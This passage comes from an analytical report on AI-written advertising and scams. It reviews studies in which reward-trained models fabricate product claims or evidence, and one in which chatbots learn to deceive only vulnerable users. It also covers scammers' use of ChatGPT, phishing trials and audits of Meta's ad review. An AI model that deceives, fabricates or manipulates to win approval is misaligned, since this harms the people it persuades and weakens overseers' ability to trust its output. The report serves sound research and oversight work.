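| Biographies | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 points | 9 → 15 | 57.1% |
| Biographies | Qwen | Text feedback | 0.5 points | 9 → 13 | 39.6% |
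| Demographics | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 8.8 points | 25 → 28 | 10.7% |
| Demographics | Llama | Text feedback | 7.1 points | 25 → 37 | 46.7% |
| Demographics | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 4.0 points | 12 → 13 | 8.5% |
| Demographics | Qwen | Text feedback | 7.8 points | 12 → 13 | 6.0% |

The study's best-known sentence, from its abstract, pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, keeps the pairing. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's sales rose by 6.3 points and its misrepresentation by 5.7%. With text feedback, its sales rose by 5.9 points and its misrepresentation by 14.0%. The study measures "sales" as shares of head-to-head choices, so the 6.3% means that the trained model's pitch won about 56% of the time, not that a shop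 would sell 6.3% more.

The 14.0% increase is from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. It depends heavily on one run of the check. For the untrained model, GPT-4o flagged 18 pitches in the first run and 26 in each of the other two. For the trained model, it flagged 28, 26 and 26. If it had flagged 26 of the untrained model's pitches in the first run too, the increase would have been less than 3%.

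The results for untrained Qwen also give an idea of the noise. An untrained model writes its pitches without regard to any audience, so its rate of misrepresentation should be the same in both sets of experiments. It was 0.91% in one and 1.17% in the other, a relative difference of almost 30%, which is twice the headline rise.

A study would need about 36,000 pitches per group to reliably detect a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, according to the sample-size formula in the previous section. El and Zou had 1,024. Meta's trial produced 640,000 variants, and checking a large sample from each group against the advertisers' products might have shown whether the rate really rises.

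Misrepresentation rose in all eight comparisons, which would be unlikely if training had no effect, though the comparisons are not independent because each untrained model is the baseline for two trained ones. The most convincing sales result is for Llama with text feedback and demographic shoppers. GPT-4o flagged 33, 36 and 41 of that model's pitches in its three runs, and never more than 29 of the untrained model's. If the pitches are treated as independent samples, even this difference would arise by chance about one time in eight.

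### Whether deception made the sales

The sales results don't strongly support the idea that the models learned to deceive because deception sells. Qwen had the largest relative rise in misrepresentation, 57.1%, with almost no gain in its win rate. Its largest gain in win rate, 7.8 points, came with only a 6.0% rise in misrepresentation. Three extra misleading pitches in 1,024 can't account for Llama's gain of about six points, even if all three won every vote. Most of Llama's gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, unless GPT-4o missed a great deal of exaggeration.

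A more mundane explanation is that training a model on its own output makes it somewhat less careful, whatever the output was selected for. A control model trained on randomly chosen pitches would help distinguish between the two explanations, but the published comparisons include only models trained to sell and models without that training.

GPT-4o may have missed many false claims. It was instructed to check whether the pitch would "directly or indirectly recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" conduct that amounts to unfair competition or a deceptive practice. This follows the language of US consumer protection law, but it is an odd way to find false product claims, because a pitch that invents a feature is itself deceptive, even if it doesn't recommend deception. It would have been more direct to ask whether every claim in the pitch appears in the product description.

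The researchers compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human annotations on 20 sales pitches. The two agreed on 18, and on the other two GPT-4o missed a misrepresentation that the humans had found. This is reassuring about obvious cases. GPT-4o also passed all ten honest pitches, but ten is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent, and the dispute concerns about 2% of pitches.

In one published example, the product was a case for a Garmin watch. Before training, the model's text did not mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning it mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described the material as soft, flexible silicone. The model had no basis for this claim because the seller's description did not mention silicone, though the claim could easily be true, since many such cases are silicone. An honest seller might not notice the addition, but it might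 matter to a buyer with an allergy.

El and Zou also tested the pitches on people recruited online, who saw pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one from untrained Llama and one from Llama trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% from the simulated shoppers. The reported p-value of 0.00016 was calculated as if every choice were independent, but the choices came from 38 people and 49 products, so the real uncertainty is larger.

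This is good evidence that training on simulated shoppers can produce text that people like better, but we can learn little from it about deception. At a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading, so the participants were almost certainly responding to honest ones. They also didn't buy anything, so they couldn't have been disappointed by a product.

The study's clearest evidence that models became less truthful comes from another task, in which they wrote social media posts about news articles. These posts were checked for numbers that did not appear in the article, which is a much more definite test. Competition for an audience evidently increased invention in some cases but not all. With text feedback and the biographical audience, the share of Qwen's posts containing such numbers rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while its win rate rose by 7.5 points. The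 share also rose with the demographic audience, from 2.7% to 4.8%. But for Llama, with the same training and the biographical audience, it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

The researchers came across one safeguard by accident when they tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. OpenAI rejected the training job for election speeches as unsafe, but accepted those for sales pitches and social media posts.

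### Ad writers at Alibaba and Baidu

Two Chinese companies have described systems that have gone beyond a trial like AdLlama's and are now used in live advertising. The more recent system was also trained partly for correctness.

Alibaba's system, from Chen and colleagues, writes varied product titles by imitating the style of successful ones. When a generated title gets more clicks than the human-written one, the two form a preference pair. The final model trains on 500,000 such pairs. Training gives more weight to a pair if the difference in click-through rate was large and if the same title won again in an identical test on other traffic.

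Learning from clicks made a considerable difference. A language model given only the product information got 9.8% fewer clicks than the human titles, while the final model got 4.8% more. At full scale since late 2024, the final model's advantage has been only 1.1% in clicks and 1.0% in revenue per thousand impressions, so test results may not predict the effect across a whole platform.

The instructions to Alibaba's model forbid fabricating details such as prices, promotions or endorsements, but Chen and colleagues do not report how often its output complies. One of the winning titles they publish, for a heated knee massager, begins "Finally Found an Efficient Heated Knee Wrap!" and promises bonus herbal pads. The merchant's original title does not mention pads, although the product information may have. The opening sounds like a satisfied customer, but no customer wrote it. It is debatable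 whether that counts as a fabricated endorsement, but a system would learn this sort of phrase from clicks.

Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, tried to build limits on ad content into its model's reward. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for search ads whose reward combines predicted conversions per impression with scores for correctness, which penalizes factual errors; relevance to the advertiser's business; and risk control, which penalizes exaggerated or misleading claims. The reward also includes scores for length, format and variety.

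In the most informative part of the paper, the researchers added these rewards one group at a time and compared the results. In the table, "semantic quality" combines correctness, relevance and risk control. All the figures come from the same point in training.

| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversions per impression | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
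| The same, plus predicted conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| The same, plus variety | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| The same, plus semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.935 |
| Full system, with some penalties applied to individual words | 0.203% | 0.939 |

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversions and cut semantic quality by a quarter. Then adding the quality reward raised semantic quality above its original level but cut predicted conversions by 43%. The first result comes close to directly demonstrating the problem that AdLlama's trial left open, because a company's own ad-writing model, rewarded for results alone, produced text that did worse on the company's own checks.

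Two things weaken the demonstration. Semantic quality combines truth with relevance, so part of the fall may reflect off-topic ads. The conversions in the table are a model's predictions, and a text can score highly by exploiting a flaw in that model, in which case the lost conversions would never have existed.

Wang and colleagues report that, with real users, the full system produced 9.2% more conversions per impression than Baidu's older production model, and the share of texts that passed an automated compliance check rose from 73% to 94%. With a model trained only to imitate good ads, conversions rose 5.3% and the share that passed was 83%. So a platform can apparently improve sales and compliance together, at least compared with an older system. Of the five versions in the table, the researchers report live results only for the full system, so it is unknown how many more sales a version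 rewarded for conversions without the quality checks would have made, or how many of its buyers would have regretted their purchases.

A text counts as compliant here if it passed Baidu's screening under advertising rules. About one in 17 generated texts still failed. These rewards address exaggeration by an honest advertiser's software, but they would do little about a careful fake shop, because its ads can use the same words as an honest shop's.

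### Persuasion and accuracy beyond advertising

The sales experiments leave much in doubt, but researchers can count false statements more easily in other tasks. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One language model acts as the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. Another acts as a juror and, after each of three rounds, states how likely it is to convict. Any evidence the prosecutor cites that isn't on the list is fabricated.

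The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 1,121 cases. El and Zou had also used Qwen3-8B. The reward was the rise in the juror's belief in guilt, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. With a skeptical juror, who began at a 10% chance of conviction, the average rise increased from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Fabrications increased from about one per case to more than six.

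This effect is far larger than the one in the sales experiment, for several possible reasons. The training directly rewarded the size of the juror's shift over many rounds of trial and error, while El and Zou's models made one pass over the winning pitches. A skeptical juror also gives a model more incentive to invent facts. False information appeared in nearly all of the trained smaller model's conversations when the juror started out skeptical, compared with 73% when the juror started out neutral. Finally, fabrications are easier to find when they can be checked against a list of evidence, so the much smaller numbers for sales pitches may partly reflect fabrications that went undetected.

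Wei and colleagues examined whether the fabrications helped by comparing the tactics used in 8,800 conversations with the juror's final belief, controlling for the strength of the case, the model and the instructions. Misrepresentation, pressure on the juror to change its mind, and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with conviction. This is a correlation, but it links deception to success, which the sales experiment did not do. Logical argument was also associated with conviction, so the models had honest ways to succeed, but the reward didn't favor them.

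The researchers also had the models trained as prosecutors play a seller who wants a buyer to view a house, a task they had not trained on. Both models fabricated substantially more than before that training, and the larger model's fabrications more than doubled. A model that writes ads might therefore learn to fabricate from training on a quite different persuasive task.

Some of the invention was not deliberate, in that the models judged their own fabrications to be true. When the researchers asked each model whether particular fabricated claims were true according to the evidence, it accepted the same false claims more often as training progressed. The error rate was even higher when the question came in the middle of the prosecutor's argument. For an advertiser, asking the tool to confirm its own claims may therefore be least useful when the tool is most persuasive.

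The same language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, acted as the juror in these experiments and judged the prosecutor's tactics. People might be less gullible than the model, or gullible in different ways. Penalties for dishonest tactics reduced their use but also made the prosecutor somewhat less persuasive.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence from people, on politics. In three experiments, 76,977 participants encountered 19 language models arguing about 707 political issues, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims for accuracy. Further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and different instructions by as much as 27%. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

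That pattern appeared with real audiences and on a far larger scale than in any sales experiment, but it doesn't prove that the falsehoods persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gains to the models' ability to find and use a lot of information quickly, and a model that makes more claims may also make more mistakes. An ad headline has room for only one or two claims, so this mechanism may be weaker in advertising than in conversation. It would be more relevant to a chatbot that answers customers after they click.

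An instruction to pursue profit may have similar effects without training. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) found that telling eight language models to maximize a company's profitability made them, on average, 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss an ambiguous safety warning.

All these experiments measure an average over an audience, but fraud depends on a minority of that audience. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained chatbots on approval from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, they learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly toward the rest.

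A test on a random sample of users would probably miss deception that targets a small, vulnerable group. If a model deceives only 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 50 conversations will see one deceptive conversation on average, and has a 36% chance of seeing none.

AdLlama could not have learned the same behavior by itself, because it writes from the advertiser's text and has no information about the person who will see the ad. But Meta's delivery system could produce a similar result by showing an exaggerated variant to the people most likely to respond to it and an accurate one to everyone else.

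## How fraud operators use generative AI

Besides persuasive text, a fraud operator needs someone to buy the ad space, talk to the people who respond and move their money. Leaked records and interviews with scam workers show in fair detail who does this work and where AI helps, but it is much harder to tell from them whether AI has increased the amount of fraud.

### Who makes the ads and who gets the money

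The best financial records come from 1.9 terabytes of data leaked from two groups of investment-scam call centers based in Israel, Eastern Europe and Georgia. Swedish Television (SVT) obtained the data and investigated it with other media and the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists. *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans* (Stocks, Mannering and colleagues, 2025) reports that the call centers persuaded at least 32,000 people to "invest" at least $275 million, an average of about $8,600 each.

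The call centers depend on affiliates, marketers who earn a commission for each customer they deliver. Qurium, a digital forensics group that worked on the leak, explains the roles in *Tell of Spring*. Affiliates build websites that collect names and phone numbers, and send people to them. Affiliate networks connect the affiliates with the fake investment firms, which the trade calls "advertisers" even though the affiliates run the ads. Tracking software records which affiliate delivered each person and whether that person paid. Gal Friedman of GetLinked, which supplies such software, told Qurium that the company has no obligation to know how customers use it, and that responsibility lies with the social media platforms.

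Qurium (2025) describes payment records showing first deposits of $250 from two victims. The call center pays the affiliate about $1,000 for such a victim, though the amount varies by country and is $1,250 for a Spaniard and $1,350 for a Canadian. The call center therefore loses money unless the victim keeps paying. An agent in its conversion department enrolls the victim, and according to Qurium's *THE MILKING*, staff are trained to take everything the victim has.

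About 7% of the people who sign up make a first deposit, so a sign-up is worth roughly $70 to the affiliate. If one click in 20 leads to a sign-up (an invented figure), the affiliate breaks even at $3.50 per click. The honest television shop from the earlier examples, which makes $10 per sale, would break even at only 50 cents per click if one click in 20 led to a sale.

Affiliates receive at least 10% of what the victims lose. Payment providers charge another 10 to 17% for handling the money, according to an explainer that Media Street republished. The call centers keep the rest and pay for staff, software and shell companies from it. One of the two groups paid affiliates at least $11 million in 12 months. Financial Mirror reports that internal expense records show more than €800,000 going to a single affiliate, called Cryp.

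The affiliate's commission depends on a first deposit, so the affiliate looks for people who will respond, much as an ad system that optimizes for conversions does. The call center deals with them afterward. The affiliate records go back to January 2021, nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT, so this trade did not need modern generative AI to get started.

Krebs on Security (2025) describes Gambler Panel, an affiliate program for fake gambling sites. The sites attract players through social media ads that falsely claim partnerships with athletes and promise a $2,500 credit. When players try to withdraw their winnings, the sites demand a "verification deposit" in cryptocurrency.

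### Ad specialists in China

In 2024 Meta hired Propellerfish, a London consultancy, to find out why its business in China produced so many banned ads. The consultancy's report describes an industry of "ad optimization specialists" who create ads for scams and banned goods and exploit weaknesses in Meta's enforcement, Horwitz and Tham (2025) reported for Reuters. "Informal" sources, including loan sharks, often financed these campaigns. Borrowing makes sense if the ads must be paid for before any victim pays, although such lenders presumably want quick repayment.

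Propellerfish found that fake and stolen accounts were widespread and that buying an account was "trivially easy". Chinese technology firms also sold tools that hid an advertiser's identity and made fraudulent ads look harmless. Reuters, summarizing the report, describes AI as a way to forge documents in case Meta tries to verify the advertiser, not as a way to write ads. "Violation or not, it doesn't make much difference for us," one specialist told a consultant posing as a customer.

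Someone who sells this service has a reason to boast, but other evidence also suggests a market for the skill. Reuters found that a Shenzhen company that says it advertises on Facebook had posted job ads for social media advertising specialists. The company gave priority to applicants who had distributed "small black goods", slang for black-market products, in Europe and America.

According to Propellerfish, would-be abusers saw Meta's enforcement as inconsistent, while TikTok was stricter and Google required thorough identity checks. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that in 18 months the company's automated systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads submitted through its Chinese partners, usually before users saw them. Google and TikTok did not respond to Reuters.

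Advantage+ now automates, for everyone, some of what these specialists do, such as making ads and improving their results. A fraudster who uses it may need less help with writing and testing. But the specialists also know how to get accounts and keep ads running, and a text generator doesn't replace that knowledge.

### Cloned celebrities

Many of the affiliates' ads use a famous person's reputation. Ben Fogle, a British television presenter, warned his Instagram followers in February 2024 about fake articles on Facebook in which he appeared to recommend a cryptocurrency investment. A man whom Stocks and colleagues call Mark said the scam began for him with a video of Fogle trading, apparently a deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person). Mark lost at least £25,000, part of an inheritance he had hoped to use for a house deposit.

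Fraud operators can impersonate public figures without deepfakes. The leak includes a fake article with the logo of CTV News, a Canadian broadcaster, in which the actor Sandra Oh supposedly reveals a secret trading platform to the talk show host Stephen Colbert. This article could have been written without AI. With AI, operators can also create video that imitates a person's face and voice, using public footage. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre described a man who lost $80,000 in cryptocurrency after seeing a deepfake interview with Elon Musk and registering through an online form.

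Facebook removed the fake articles about Fogle after a letter from his lawyers, but they soon reappeared. His lawyers also had trouble finding them, because the ads went only to selected people. Meta's policy prohibits such ads, and in 2024 the company announced that it was testing facial recognition against them.

An operator can use AI to quickly replace a removed ad with a version that has different wording, another celebrity or a new language. A filter that looks for copies of the old ad may miss the new one. But if the platform also closes the account, the operator needs another account, and AI makes that easier only where it helps to forge documents. AI may help operators more by translating ads than by replacing them. If a Canadian victim earns the affiliate $1,350, the affiliate has a reason to use a tool that writes fluent Canadian English.

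### What scam workers use AI for

The most direct evidence comes from people who worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of trafficking. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders about romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds a relationship over weeks before suggesting a fake investment. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% contacted targets and gained their trust. The other 13% included the senior staff who took the money. One trafficking victim said a replica of an investment website, with its source code, cost a little over $200.

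From late 2024 the researchers asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They pasted in victims' messages to get replies, used it to translate into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese, or had it rewrite drafts in the style of an "upper-class professional". Face-swapping on short video calls was also routine. Fewer than 35% described trying to automate their work, such as by generating many different opening messages or using AI to chat with several victims at once.

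All 34 insiders interviewed used ChatGPT in their work, but none reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle was cost, since trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for a model through its API. Senior specialists handled the final stage themselves because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. The interviewees were not a random sample, and they described private conversations more than paid ads.

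OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network, very likely in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write promotional text for a fake dating service called Klub Romantis. The scammers ran the text as paid social media ads aimed at Indonesian men, with keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". Men who clicked reached an AI chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist, which sent them to the messaging app Telegram through a tracking link. There, human workers using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". The network had departments called Lead Generation, Reception Team and Supervisor Team.

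Another network in the same report invented at least six law firms that offered to recover money lost to earlier scams, and promoted them in posts and online ads. The scammers used ChatGPT to make fake bar association cards, but they mostly used it to translate messages. A third operation, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), made dating personas, investment promotions and forged passports. In each case the victim numbers and losses come from the scammers' own messages, which OpenAI could not verify.

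OpenAI concludes that targeted ads were probably a key driver of engagement in the dating scam, and that AI-generated content by itself does not seem to have been decisive in the operations it studied. As an AI company, OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but some evidence supports it. In a separate political campaign, some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI's earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), similarly found that a Cambodian scam network was trying to make its existing work more efficient, not building a new kind of operation around AI.

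OpenAI also says that people use ChatGPT up to three times more often to identify scams than to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. We can't infer much about the net effect from this ratio, because checking a suspicious message protects one person, while a scammer can show one generated ad to thousands.

### Trials of AI-written scam messages

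Several research teams have sent AI-written scam messages to real people. Most used phishing emails, which try to get the recipient to click a harmful link. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the email to the recipient.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early trial. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. An AI tool researched the recipients online and wrote to them individually, and 54% clicked. The click rate was also 54% for an email written by human experts, 56% for AI emails with some human help, and 12% for an adapted piece of ordinary spam. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same rates.

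With only about 25 people in each group, the tie between AI and the experts is weak evidence that they are equally good. The true difference could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI used details about each person's projects and colleagues.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters to send 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked. The trial shows that such emails can fool older people, but it doesn't show that AI made them more effective, because there was no human-written email for comparison. Carrier Management (2025) reports that five of the nine email versions drew clicks. This is weak evidence that some versions worked better than others, because with only 12 clicks, two or three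 of nine equally good emails would probably have drawn none.

In a later, much larger trial, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*).

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
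| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper reports a 10.0% click rate for the AI-personalized emails because it divides clicks by emails sent, not emails delivered. Its main finding is that AI personalization almost triples the click rate, but part of that difference comes from who received which email. Only people with public information online could get a personalized email, and most of the generic emails went to people without any. Among the 600 people who had public information but were assigned generic emails, click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% by subgroup and averaged about 6%. Among comparable people, then, personalization seems to have less than doubled the click rate.

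The human researcher's emails still did far better than the AI's, but each took seven minutes. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, that is $1.75 per email and about $7 per click. The AI's emails cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. A fraudster with a long list of addresses would therefore choose the AI even though it writes worse emails.

These rates may understate those of real attacks. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by one of the institutes involved, notes that the staff had received training and knew about the exercise, and that the researchers used only simple models for personalization. On the other hand, the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through.

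Two other studies asked people for their opinions instead of recording clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants gave AI-written emails a higher realism rating (4.17) than another group gave real phishing emails (3.77). *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people to judge AI-written messages that varied across four levels of workplace detail, and to say what they would do with each. These participants knew the messages were simulated phishing, so their answers don't show how often such messages would work in a real inbox.

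Gressel and colleagues tested a longer deception, in which 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners for a week, not knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) installed the AI's app and four (18%) installed the human's. If all four also installed the AI's app, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If fewer did, the evidence is weaker. The apps also differed, since the AI's was a productivity app and the human's was a puzzle app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so an experienced scammer might have done better.

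### From messages to ads

Ads usually show the same text to many people, so the generic emails in the German trial are a closer comparison than the personalized ones. The generic email written by AI had no measurable advantage over the one written by a human, although the two used different pretexts, a survey invitation and a password reset.

A spear phisher has to write a new message for each person, and AI removes most of that work, whereas an advertiser writes one ad and then pays for every impression. At 10 cents per impression, as in the earlier auction example, 10,000 impressions cost $1,000, so saving seven minutes of writing hardly matters. The saving begins to matter when the fraudster needs a hundred versions for testing, or new ones every day because the platform keeps removing the old ones. AI should also save much more on a video of a celebrity than on a headline.

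Extra clicks on an ad may also bring in few extra victims. In the leaked call center records, 13 of every 14 people who signed up never made a deposit, and signing up already goes further than clicking. None of these trials involved sending out many variants and then showing the most successful ones to more of the audience, so they don't test the process that an ad platform runs.

The closest real-world evidence on engagement concerns unpaid posts. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) studied 120 Facebook Pages that each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Some of the Pages tried to sell products that did not exist or to collect personal details. Facebook sometimes recommended the images to people who did not follow the Pages, and the researchers suspect it did so because the images attracted engagement.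 One Page had belonged to a touring band and had about 9,400 followers. After someone took it over, renamed it "Life Nature" and began posting AI-generated images, it gained about 300,000 followers in roughly a week, though some may have been fake.

### Whose AI tools

Nearly all of this evidence concerns tools that operators chose for themselves, such as ChatGPT and face-swapping software, rather than the generative ad tools that platforms provide. ChatGPT can write an ad, but it has no data on how Facebook users responded to the last one unless the operator supplies the results. A platform can train its tool on those responses, as Meta did with AdLlama, and test the output on its own users.

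Fraudsters could easily write the first version of an ad with ChatGPT and let Advantage+ produce the variants. Horwitz found that Meta's systems offered to use AI to improve his test ads, which promised impossible investment returns. This shows that the tools were available to such an advertiser, but not how many real fraudsters accept the offer.

Apparently nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share of scam ads made with either kind of tool. OpenAI can see what its own users ask for, but not what they do with other companies' models or with models on their own computers. Counting news reports of AI scams wouldn't give the share either. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that incident counts mix together how often people report harm, how widely they use AI and how often that use does harm. Meta is better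 placed to measure part of the share, because it knows which ads used its generative tools and which ads it later removed as scams.

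## Outside tests and audits of live ad platforms

Outsiders can't see which scam ads Meta's generative tools helped to write, but they can buy test ads, record the ads that volunteers see, and search ad libraries for scams. Among such tests, the purchase Horwitz made for Reuters in November 2025 covers the most steps, from getting an account to receiving AI-written variants.

### Ads that promised 10% a week

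The reporter set up a flimsy website and some Facebook pages for a cryptocurrency business under his own name. His ads showed money raining down on a man at a computer and asked whether viewers wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% over a year. Meta prohibits ads for get-rich-quick schemes, so its review should have rejected them.

When the reporter tried this without help, Meta's systems quickly shut the advertising down. He then looked for accounts that Meta polices less strictly. Meta sells most of its ads in China through 11 large agencies. When its software flags an ad from one of their accounts, the ad keeps running until a person reviews it. Smaller resellers rent these accounts out. The reporter approached three resellers, based in Vietnam, Hong Kong and Estonia, showed them his ad text and told them he did not intend to follow Meta's rules. None objected.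 They set up accounts within hours for $30 or less each, plus a slightly higher commission than usual.

Before the ads ran, Advantage+ offered ten variants with new pictures, including AI-generated people of different ethnicities. Some also had new text. The reporter had cleared his own wording with lawyers and limited it to the question about returns. One of Meta's versions included the question "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and an offer of "a steady weekly income with our proven system", though no such system existed. Meta suggested that he authorize all the variants so that its software could test them and put his money into the best performers. He declined, partly because some of the claims would have broken Reuters' rule against false statements.

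The reporter's own version of the ad went live within about 20 minutes. According to Meta's statistics, it reached more than 20,000 users in the US, Europe, India and Brazil. After four days it had drawn well over 100 clicks and more than three dozen inquiries, including one from a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work. The reporter told the people who inquired that the offer was too good to be true.

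If he spent the planned $300, each inquiry cost him about $8. In the leaked call center records, affiliates earned roughly $70 for each sign-up they supplied. An inquiry is a weaker sign of interest than a sign-up, and one from India or Brazil would probably earn less than one from Canada, but the gap between $8 and $70 still leaves plenty of room for profit.

The variants are the part of the test most relevant to amplification. The sales experiments had shown that a language model can add claims the seller never made, and here a platform's own tool did so for an ad that the platform's rules forbid, making the offer sound more reliable. One ad and ten suggestions are too few to show how often this happens, and because the variants never ran, we don't know whether they would have drawn more clicks.

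On this budget, testing might not have helped much anyway. If ten variants had split an audience of 20,000, each would have reached about 2,000 people and drawn roughly ten clicks, far too few to identify the best one unless the differences were very large. A fraudster who spends thousands of dollars would have more data to compare variants, as would Meta's system if it could use results from similar ads.

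A researcher could measure the effect by running the original ad and the full set of variants on equal budgets and sending everyone who clicked to a warning page. But this experiment would show false claims to thousands of people, which is presumably why nobody seems to have published one.

Meta's Andy Stone replied that company policy forbids its Chinese partners from working with foreign resellers. Meta had listed two of the three resellers in a public directory of "trusted experts". It deleted the directory after Reuters presented its evidence, and said it was reviewing the program. The published reply doesn't mention the AI-written variants.

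### Other test purchases

The reporter's result is hard to generalize because he used protected accounts, which most advertisers don't have. Other testers have used ordinary accounts, with mixed results.

Which?'s *How our fake 'scam' ad breezed through Facebook's approvals process* describes a test the British consumer group ran before Facebook had a UK button for reporting scam ads. The group copied a fake ad for Tesco supermarket vouchers and linked it to a crude website with no working buttons. Facebook's terms said it might reject an ad whose landing page was not fully functional, but this one was live within a couple of hours. For £15, it reached almost 4,000 people in a day. Most of the 34 comments pointed out that it was fake, and some came from Tesco employees. Facebook then took it down for violating its policies. A second ad, for a cryptocurrency opportunity, did not pass the initial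 review.

Facebook's review caught a cryptocurrency ad from an ordinary account but missed an ad for a supermarket voucher. Similarly, Horwitz's cryptocurrency ads got through only with a protected account. Two testers and a handful of ads are too few to establish a pattern, but software may find words like "crypto" more easily than a misused brand name.

City AM's *Scammers can create fake Facebook and Google ads ‘within hours’* reports a test from July 2020 in which the same group invented a water brand called Remedii and a company that gave pseudo-medical advice about hydration. Google approved the group's ad in under an hour. The group needed only a Gmail account, and Google didn't ask for identification or check that the business existed. Google has since begun verifying advertisers more widely, so the same test might well fail now.

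The closest thing to a test purchase on TikTok involved election ads. Fortune (2024) reports that the nonprofit Global Witness submitted eight ads containing falsehoods about the US presidential election, and TikTok approved four of them although it bans all political ads. TikTok said it would keep enforcing the ban. With only eight ads, the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Global Witness also found that the companies, especially Facebook, had improved since a similar test two years earlier. The test did not cover scam ads, on which TikTok may do worse because an election lie is easier to check than an offer of cheap televisions.

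The NATO StratCom COE, a research center on online manipulation, bought sponsored content on Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube. The campaign cost €252 and drew 206,234 views, or about €1.20 per thousand, along with 17,442 fake comments. The researchers also bought ready-made fake advertising accounts for Meta, TikTok and YouTube. They were not testing scams, but a scammer whose account has been closed could buy a replacement in the same market.

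Test purchases probably make ad review look weaker on average than it is, because a test in which the platform rejects the fake ad is less newsworthy. One exception is SoyaCincau's *I tried to create scam ads on Facebook. Here’s what happened* (2022), in which a reporter for the Malaysian technology site prepared a fake brand, graphics, a website and a Facebook page, and found approval "a lot harder" to get than expected. Generative AI has since made much of that preparation easier.

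### What happens when people report scam ads

Consumer groups have also tested how platforms respond to reports of scam ads. *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026), by the European consumer federation BEUC, covers 893 ads for financial scams that BEUC's members reported in 13 countries between December 2025 and March 2026.

| Platform | Ads reported | Removed after the report | Report rejected | Report ignored | Gone before the platform reviewed it |
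|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 503 | 146 (29%) | 216 (43%) | 90 (18%) | 51 (10%) |
| TikTok | 360 | 79 (22%) | 74 (21%) | 73 (20%) | 134 (37%) |
| Google | 30 | 18 (60%) | 7 (23%) | 5 (17%) | 0 |

News reports repeated that the platforms took down only 27% of the ads. That figure doesn't count the 185 ads in the last column as removed. Counting them raises the share to 48% overall, and from 22% to 59% for TikTok. But an ad that disappears before anyone reviews the report may already have reached most of its audience.

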